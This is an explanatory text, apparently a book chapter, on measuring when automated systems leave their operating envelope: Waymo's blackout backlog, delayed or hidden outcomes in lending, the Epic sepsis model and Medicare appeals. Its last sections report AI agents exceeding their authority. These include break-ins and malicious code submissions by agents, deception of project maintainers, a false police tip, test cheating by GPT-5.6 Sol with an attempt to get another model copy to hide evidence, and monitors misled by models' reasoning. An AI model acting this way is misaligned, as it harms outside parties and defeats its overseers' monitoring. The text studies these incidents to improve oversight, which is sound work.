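On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. They passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.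 Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

A dark traffic light was a condition the cars could handle, so a check of each car against its ODD might have found nothing wrong. The problem arose because many cars needed help at once. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If the service depends on quick answers from people, the number of requests those people can handle is an operating condition and belongs in the ODD with the weather and the streets.

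Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive 10 a minute and nobody waits long. In a power cut they receive 60 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. A daily count would reveal this too late. A requests-per-minute metric with a threshold of 30 would warn the company while the assistants could still keep up. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is unclear how early such a metric would have signalled the problem.

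Robotaxis can also block each other, as shown in images that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to. Assistants may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A company could therefore measure how many cars are stopped within the same few streets, as well as how long each has been waiting.

A lack of requests for help does not show that a system is inside its envelope, because a system sends one only when it detects its own uncertainty. A car that misreads a scene with confidence will not send a request, nor will software that gives a forged application a score of 720. A car may also be unable to send one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the same power cut disabled mobile networks, and discusses the danger of cars losing contact with their remote assistants. The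 number of requests could then fall just as more cars needed help. An organisation that relies on requests should also have each system regularly send a message confirming that it is still connected, and treat missing messages as a possible envelope exit.

The meaning of the count changes when the rules for asking change. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now refining them for a larger fleet. Its cars would receive more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This may well be safer than leaving cars stationary in traffic, but a fall in requests after the update would not show that the cars were meeting fewer difficult situations. The lender would have the same problem if its underwriters were overworked and it narrowed the range of scores it sends them. For a few months after such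 a change, it could also count the applications the old rule would have referred, to tell whether its applicants had changed.

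## Measuring errors and harm when the true outcome is late or unknown

The lender can use an input check to detect that its applicants have changed, but not to count its wrong decisions. Counting errors requires ground truth, the true outcome used to judge a decision, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient fell ill. That outcome often arrives late. Nobody observes it for applicants the lender rejected, and sometimes the decision itself changes it.

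### Outcomes that arrive late

The lender does not know whether a loan has met its standard until twelve months have passed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, describes this wait as a blind period, in which an organisation depends on substitute evidence of unknown quality. If the lender makes 10,000 loans a quarter and a fault appears today, it will make about 40,000 more loans before the first affected loan has a twelve-month result.

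*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how much delays in learning outcomes matter by simulating a decline in a classifier for mental-health data. An alarm was set to sound if the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell more than 5 percent from its starting level. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm sounded shortly after the decline began. The researchers also tested delays of a week, a month and a year. With the delays they consider realistic for mental health, months to years, the alarm never sounded before the simulation ended.

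In the simulation, monitoring the inputs did not help detect the classifier's decline. Comparing all 22 inputs with the reference data produced scattered alerts even before the decline, and the alerts were unrelated to its size. Tests on the three most influential inputs found no change. One simulation cannot show how often real systems decline without a clear change in their inputs.

The lender can shorten the wait by watching for an earlier sign, such as a borrower who is 30 days late in the third month. This is a proxy, so as each month's loans mature, the lender has to check that early lateness still predicts the final result. Hospitals can also use a proxy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports. The hospital compares these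 with the predictions of its imaging software, and staff inspect the disagreements. The review warns that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong too. If the language model misreads 5 percent of reports, imaging software that is always right will appear to be wrong 5 percent of the time.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender's repayment records cover only people who received a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can see. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing as well as credit. For instance, a hospital may never learn that an untested patient had the disease.

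The lender promised equally creditworthy applicants the same chance of approval, but it cannot test that promise from its ledger alone. Among borrowers who repaid, the approval rate is 100 percent in every group, because only approved applicants had loans to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes measuring disparity only among accepted people as the naive approach. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it compares approval rates, which can be calculated without knowing who repaid.

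Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people who resemble those missing from it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason, in the lender's case, is that it has approved nobody with a score below 620, so the sample contains nobody in that range to give more weight to.

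Another difficulty is that human decision-makers may know more than the records contain, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. For example, an underwriter may approve someone with a score of 630 after seeing a signed job offer that never enters the database. Borrowers like this will probably repay more often than declined applicants with the same score. In such cases, the paper can give only a range of possible results. Narrowing the range to one value requires assuming that the recorded data explain who was selected and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

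De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' judgments in cases where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable where the experts are usually right. But if underwriters consistently decline people who would have repaid, the method wrongly counts those people as defaults.

A more direct remedy is to approve a few declined applicants at random. In the earlier example of two groups, the software approved 450 of the 500 people in group B who would repay. It declined the other 50, along with 450 people who would not repay. If the lender makes loans to a random tenth of the 500 declined applicants, about 5 of the 50 new borrowers will repay. Each new borrower represents ten declined applicants, so the lender estimates that the software declined 50 creditworthy applicants and approved 90 percent of all creditworthy applicants in the group. The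 estimate is rough because the sample is small. In about 94 percent of such samples, between 2 and 9 borrowers would repay, giving an estimated approval rate between 83 and 96 percent.

The other 45 or so borrowers fall behind, which costs the lender money and hurts people it had good reason to decline. The lender could limit the experiment to small loans and scores just under the cut-off, but it would then learn little about applicants with lower scores. The envelope must also allow for the experiment, since the software may not otherwise approve applicants who score below 620. Asking an underwriter to review a random sample of declined files is cheaper and harms nobody. The underwriter may find a mistyped income, but cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

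### Decisions that change the outcome

Suppose hospital software warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if nobody intervened. Doctors treat the patients early and prevent half of these cases. Only 30 patients develop sepsis, so the software's warnings appear to have been right 30 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. More effective treatment would make the software appear even less accurate. The lender has the same problem if an underwriter offers a risky applicant a smaller loan and the applicant repays it.

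An organisation can avoid this by running the software silently, recording its predictions without letting anyone act on them. This gives a cleaner measurement, but nobody benefits from the warnings during the test. A silent test is also less useful to the lender than to a hospital, because a lender that runs a new credit model alongside the old one still sees outcomes only for applicants whom the old model or an underwriter approved.

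### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent.

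At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33 percent of stays with sepsis (its sensitivity), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Only 12 percent of flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff had to deal with about eight flagged stays for each one that did. The model missed 1,709 cases while sending alerts for 18 percent of all stays, according to a press summary from NHLBI, the US heart and lung research institute.

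The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83. The gap was found because a hospital that used the model tested it against a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. His team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare. Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

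The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on them may come too late to be useful. Only 7 percent of all sepsis cases were missed by clinicians and flagged by the model. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

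Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. With thresholds set to detect 60 percent of cases, the results were:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
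| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, and this time the results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the score needed to detect 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

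The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42 percent. Excluding them is fair when judging the model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know how many sepsis patients get a useful warning should include them.

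The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This is reassuring, but diagnoses could still have risen among flagged patients and fallen among others without changing the total.

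In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis.

| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
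| Sepsis-3, for clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

With the same model, the number of cases more than doubled from the strictest definition to the broadest. A hospital that changed its definition mid-year could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the model, so a metric based on ground truth also needs a fixed definition of ground truth.

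### Estimating errors without outcomes

The lender can estimate its errors from the model's predicted probabilities while it waits for outcomes. Suppose the model gives 800 borrowers a 3 percent chance of falling behind and another 200 a 10 percent chance. The lender would expect 24 late borrowers in the first group and 20 in the second, or 4.4 percent overall. Confidence-Based Performance Estimation (CBPE), a method from the monitoring company NannyML, uses the same idea to estimate accuracy, precision and other measures.

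The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 percent fall behind. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, calibration deteriorates and CBPE typically overestimates performance. In the earlier example of the large employer that closed, the estimate could stay at 4.4 percent while 9 percent of borrowers fell behind.

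Importance weighting uses past outcomes instead of the model's confidence. If borrowers with long credit histories fell behind 3 percent of the time and those with short histories 10 percent, the lender can apply these rates to the current mix. When the share with short histories rises from 20 to 40 percent, the estimate rises from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, just under the lender's limit. This is more useful than a PSI value because it expresses the change as loans that go bad. But the method assumes that the 3 and 10 percent rates still hold, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption among such methods. The paper also considers population changes that occur together with data faults. For example, if a software update records missing incomes as zero, applicants may seem poorer than they are.

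Another approach measures disagreement between models. Several models may fit the old data equally well but give different answers for new applicants, which suggests that the old data are no longer enough to determine the right answer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor of this kind that does not need the training data after deployment. Under certain assumptions, it has statistical guarantees that it will detect harmful changes and seldom react to harmless ones. In the experiments, however, its detection rate varied more between runs, so it needs careful setup.

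No method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect a change that affects neither. The lender should therefore save each month's estimate and compare it with the ledger a year later. If the estimates have usually been too low, the lender has reason to distrust the current one.

### Tests that signal only harmful changes

Once outcomes arrive, the lender still has to decide whether a bad run is more than chance. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false alarm rate is unsuitable for repeated use. If the lender ran one every week on new, independent data, it would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed.

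Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed tests that can run continuously without raising the false alarm rate. The tests also ignore changes that do little damage. If $R_0$ is the error rate under the original conditions, $R$ is the current one and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the organisation will tolerate, the test signals only when there is enough evidence that

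$$R > R_0 + \varepsilon$$

A lender with an original late-payment rate of 4 percent and a tolerance of 2 percentage points has a limit of 6 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A related test works like a bet, and its arithmetic is easier to follow. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a borrower falls behind and by 0.968 whenever one does not. Each factor is the probability of that result at a late-payment rate of 9 percent divided by its probability at 6 percent.

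If the true rate is 6 percent or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore check the stake after every loan and signal an exit when it reaches 20. This takes about 430 loans if the true rate is 9 percent, and about 150 if it is 12 percent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected detection delay of its method shrinks as the harm grows.

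*WATCH* (2025), also in the betting family, uses weighted martingales to make monitoring adaptive. A martingale is the mathematical equivalent of a gambler's money in a fair game. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to control false alarms while shortening the time to detection. Prediction-powered methods combine many predicted outcomes with a few true ones. Suppose a model predicts that 5 percent of all current borrowers will fall behind. In a random sample with known outcomes, it predicted 4.6 percent but 6.6 percent fell behind. The lender adds the 2-point difference to get an estimate of 7 percent.

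The 2026 paper tests the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay detection of a recent problem. If 10,000 loans go bad at a rate of 4 percent and later ones at 9 percent, the overall average does not pass 6 percent until about 6,700 more loans have matured. A method designed to find a change at an unknown date suits the lender better. All these tests need true outcomes, though, so even one that needs only 150 loans cannot signal a problem until those loans are old enough to judge.

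### Groups hidden inside an average

Suppose the lender applied its 6 percent limit to each group separately. A small group could then be far over the limit and hardly affect the total, as in this quarter's lending, a year later:

| | Loans | 90 days behind | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| Everyone else | 9,850 | 493 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 514 | 5.1% |

Seasonal workers fall behind at more than twice the permitted rate but add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. A separate metric for them would reveal the problem, but it would be noisy because the lender makes only about 50 such loans a month. If their true late-payment rate were exactly 6 percent, the measured rate would still be 12 percent or more in about 8 percent of months. If the true rate were 14 percent, the group would appear to be within the limit in about 7 percent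 of months. Combining several months reduces both false alarms and missed breaches but delays the signal.

A confidence interval usually shows this uncertainty, but not always. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, only one of 1,397 obstetric admissions involved sepsis under the public health definition. The model's AUC for that group was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Under Sepsis-3, which also identified only one case, the AUC was 0.80. Each AUC reflects where the model ranked a single patient, even though the narrow interval makes 0.04 look precise. With so few cases, the hospital would learn more from the patient's record than from the AUC. The number of true cases should appear beside every subgroup rate.

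### What appeals can show

When outcomes are missing, a successful appeal is evidence that a decision was wrong. The best-documented figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve care before paying for it. Both staff and software review the requests, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of software alone.

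In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, that is 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. The share of all denials that would have been overturned on appeal could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if none of the other 885 would have been overturned, to about 98 percent, if all of them would have been.

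People who appeal probably have stronger cases, or more help, than those who do not. A random sample avoids this problem. In an earlier review, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and found that 13 percent of them met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded, so at least 6 percent of denials were overturned. The random review found about twice that share, but far less than 80 percent. An appeal may succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, so the two measures differ, but the comparison is still a strong reason not to treat the appeal success rate as an error rate.

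KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, the latest year available, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials people appealed. These rates are not directly comparable with earlier figures, so they do not show whether denials rose or appeals became less successful. They cover six large insurers, exclude urgent requests, and weight each insurer by its enrolment. Insurers were required to publish only percentages, so a reader cannot tell whether a success rate of zero means that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

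Success rates also depend on the appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may encourage the insurer to examine its denials closely at the first appeal and overturn more of them. Medicaid managed care plans, which have no such automatic review, overturned 47 percent of appealed denials.

Appeals are most useful for deciding where to look next. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers denied 12 percent, people appealed 18 percent of the denials, and 95 percent of the appeals succeeded. For inpatient rehabilitation, only 43 percent of appeals succeeded, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. Insurers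 also denied 40 percent of nursing facility requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, but only 11 percent of everyone else's, a difference that the overall denial rate does not show. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of this care, as Connole reported. Those variations may explain why insurers check these requests closely, but not why they reverse nearly every appealed denial.

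An insurer with figures like these should review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. The lender should do the same if most complaints about one kind of refusal succeed. A low number of complaints would be poor evidence that its refusals are sound, since many declined applicants go to another lender without complaining.

### Overrides and deference

Staff who override the software provide similar evidence, and they do so much sooner than the repayment ledger. Suppose the lender's software starts adding a recommendation to each borderline application. Underwriters override 100 of 1,000 recommendations in January and 40 of 1,000 in June. If every override corrects a real error, either of these explanations fits:

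| | January | June, if the software improved | June, if underwriters deferred more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 120 | 48 | 120 |
| Overrides | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accepted | 20 | 8 | 80 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of June, but underwriters accept ten times as many wrong recommendations in the second. To tell which version occurred, the lender can have another underwriter decide 200 of the June applications without seeing the software's recommendations. At the June rate, the original underwriters would have overridden about 8 of them. If the new underwriter disagrees with the software on about 24, the more likely explanation is that the original underwriters were deferring to the software more than before.

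Underwriters also disagree with each other, so the lender needs to know how often. It can have two of them decide the same applications independently, without seeing any recommendation. If they differ on 12 percent of cases, 24 disagreements with the software out of 200 would not be evidence that the software had made 24 mistakes.

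## Measuring when an AI agent exceeds its authority

The lender's loan software can only approve, decline or refer an application, so staff can check each decision against the agreed cut-offs. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, such as opening files, sending messages, filling in forms or running code. Nobody can list all its possible steps in advance, and two attempts at the same task may take different routes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such systems and argues for judging an agent on the whole course of its actions, in context, as well as on its separate parts.

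### Access and authority

Suppose the lender has an agent collect missing paperwork, and one of its tasks is to get proof of income from a single applicant. The agent works through a staff account that can open all 80,000 customer files, edit records and send email. If it opens another customer's file to see what an acceptable payslip looks like, the system grants the request and records no error, because the agent's credentials allow it. A metric that counted refused requests would stay at zero, even though the agent's task did not cover opening that file.

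The agent's envelope therefore has to state permitted actions, resources and purposes. For this task, it might be:

- Actions: read the applicant's file, email the applicant and attach a document to the application. The agent may not change income figures or submit forms on other organisations' websites.
- Resources: one customer file, the lender's own email system, three messages and one hour.
- Purpose: completing this application. Reading the same file to decide whom to offer a credit card is outside the envelope.

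Limits on resources catch harm that builds up over many steps, such as sending the same person 40 reminders when one would be harmless. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a similar problem in the safeguards that AI developers describe in public. Code review evaluates each change separately, so it can miss the combined effect of many small changes. They also point out that a control is no stricter than the policy it enforces, and that the public documents do not specify who writes the policies behind several important controls.

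In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on agents whose access was wider than their authority. According to the report, the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools during a simulated hacking exercise, but some used it to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it. Nobody had told the agents to avoid such actions. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed the instruction.

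Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar omission in its own security exercises. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. They also said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

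Later tests give that view partial support. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reran models from partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Written limits evidently influence some models more than others, so an organisation still has to measure whether its agent keeps to them.

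A metric that counts broken rules also misses violations of limits that nobody wrote down. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks with randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A count of broken instructions might have left out the tip, although hardly anyone would say the agent had authority to send it. The lender could prevent such gaps by forbidding every action that its envelope does not list, as it does with loans, but the agent would then stop more often during legitimate work.

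### Agreeing on which actions count

To calculate a rate of unauthorised actions, the lender needs a written set of constraints, people to label actions against it, and a check on how far those people agree. A high overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose two labellers read the same 1,000 actions and each marks 20 as unauthorised, but only 10 actions appear on both lists. They agree on 980 actions, or 98 percent, but nearly all of that agreement is about obviously harmless actions.

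Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two people who each marked 2 percent of actions at random would agree 96.08 percent of the time, so kappa here is 0.0192 divided by 0.0392, or about 0.49, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The disagreement also affects the rate, which is 1 percent if an action counts only when both labellers mark it and 3 percent if one mark is enough. The lender should settle this rule, and the wording of its constraints, before it sees the results. Mirto and colleagues also fixed their definitions beforehand in their review, and two people then used them to classify all 262 papers independently.

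Their paper offers no ready-made limit for the lender to adopt. It describes its case studies from medicine, industry and transport as constructed examples, not empirical evidence, and the thresholds in them as illustrative.

Labellers should also judge the action separately from the agent's explanation for it. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards seeing the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. A metric that counted only knowing violations could have given different results for the same break-ins in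 the two reports.

### Rates by action, task and run

If an agent takes $A$ actions and $U$ of them are unauthorised, its rate of unauthorised actions is $U/A$. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. For runs and tasks, the simplest measure is the share with at least one unauthorised action, so a run with ten unauthorised actions counts once.

These rates can move in different directions. If each action independently has a chance $q$ of being unauthorised, the share of runs with at least one violation is

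$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of actions in a run. With $q$ at 0.1 percent, about 5 percent of runs with 50 actions contain a violation, but 63 percent of runs with 1,000 actions do. A lender that gives its agent longer jobs could therefore see a steady rate per action while violations spread to most of its runs. Retries have a similar effect on tasks. If one run in 20 contains a violation and the agent tries every task three times, about 14 percent of tasks are affected.

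Harmless actions can also dilute the rate per action. An agent that checks its inbox every ten seconds adds thousands of them to the denominator and improves its rate without behaving any better. The lender can reduce this problem by counting only actions that could affect someone, such as opening a customer's file, sending a message or changing a record.

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It tested seven models, and its figures allow this breakdown:

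| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 16 |

The report omits the total number of actions the agents took, so readers cannot calculate a rate per action. If the agents averaged 500 actions per run, the total would be 61,000 and the rate about 0.03 percent. A writer could then report the same events as either 8 percent or 0.03 percent.

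Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not independent evidence. The runs also influenced one another, because some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent for the share of runs, but it assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. AISI warns that it cannot tell from so few cases, all under unusual test conditions, how often agents would act this way elsewhere.

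One of those conditions was task difficulty. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits, although some agents broke them even when they had the information they needed. An agent that can finish its work within its authority has less reason to exceed it.

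The measured rate of violations depends heavily on how many of the counted runs gave the model an occasion to exceed its limits. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but nothing had gone wrong with the set-up in most of those runs. In a simulated exercise designed to tempt the model, where the only solution lay outside the stated limits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, because the models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

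The lender could run a milder version of this test by giving its agent 100 tasks that are impossible within its authority, such as getting a payslip from an applicant who never replies, and counting how often the agent stops and reports failure. This would show more about how the agent treats its limits than 100 tasks with cooperative applicants.

### Whether a violation can count as success

Organisations usually measure both how much work an agent completes and how often it exceeds its authority. They must then decide how to score a task the agent completed by breaking a rule. This choice dominated a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems.

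METR was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent can complete half the time. During the tests, the model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

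| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Excluding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

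Suppose the lender's agent completes 70 of 100 tasks within its authority, completes 20 by exceeding it, and fails at 10. Its success rate is 70 percent if violations count as failures, 90 percent if they count as successes, and 87.5 percent if the lender leaves them out. Counting them as failures gives no credit for breaking the rules, but it makes an agent that opened private files look the same as one that gave up. It is better to report all three groups separately.

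A low count of violations can also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had detected and reported incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the count therefore needs independent support, for example from planted tests.

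### Stopping an action before it takes effect

A person usually cannot approve each of an agent's steps, so many organisations put an automatic guard between the agent and the systems it uses. Two metrics describe how well the guard works: the share of unauthorised actions it blocks before they take effect, and the share of legitimate actions it blocks. The lender needs both, because a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first.

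Suppose the lender's agent takes 100,000 actions in a month, spread evenly over 2,000 tasks, and 100 of the actions are unauthorised. The guard blocks 95 of those 100, but it also blocks 1 percent of the legitimate actions, which is 999. Each task has 50 actions, so if the wrongful blocks fall at random, about 40 percent of tasks have at least one. Staff who repeatedly have to step in when the agent is wrongly blocked may switch off the guard, so the lender should report wrongful blocks per task as well as per action.

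The lender should also record who stopped each action. In AISI's most serious case, a volunteer or employee of the software project read the malicious code and rejected it. The Philadelphia police say their system marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the centre that handles such information. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry removed a malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Other people's safeguards limited the harm in each case, so an organisation that counted these as successful blocks would overstate how well its own controls worked. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

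Anthropic later tested which of its controls would have caught its three original incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and a filter used in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. Two out of three is weak evidence about future incidents, since it is compatible with a true success rate from about 9 to 99 percent. Controls that an organisation develops after an incident may also be better at catching that incident than at catching new ones.

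Another set of monitors, which examined the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. This is another reason to measure what an agent did separately from its stated reasons. At the lender, a guard should check which file the agent opened, even if the agent gave a sensible reason for opening it.

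The monitoring delay also matters. Carlucci and colleagues question whether 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds completes 180 in that time. If one of those actions sends a customer's bank statements to a stranger, stopping the agent later does not get the statements back.

### Time to discovery

When no guard stops an unauthorised action, the harm may depend on how long it goes unnoticed. Time to discovery runs from the action to the moment when someone who can respond learns about it. The recent cases range from days to months:

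| Case | When it happened | When the organisation discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
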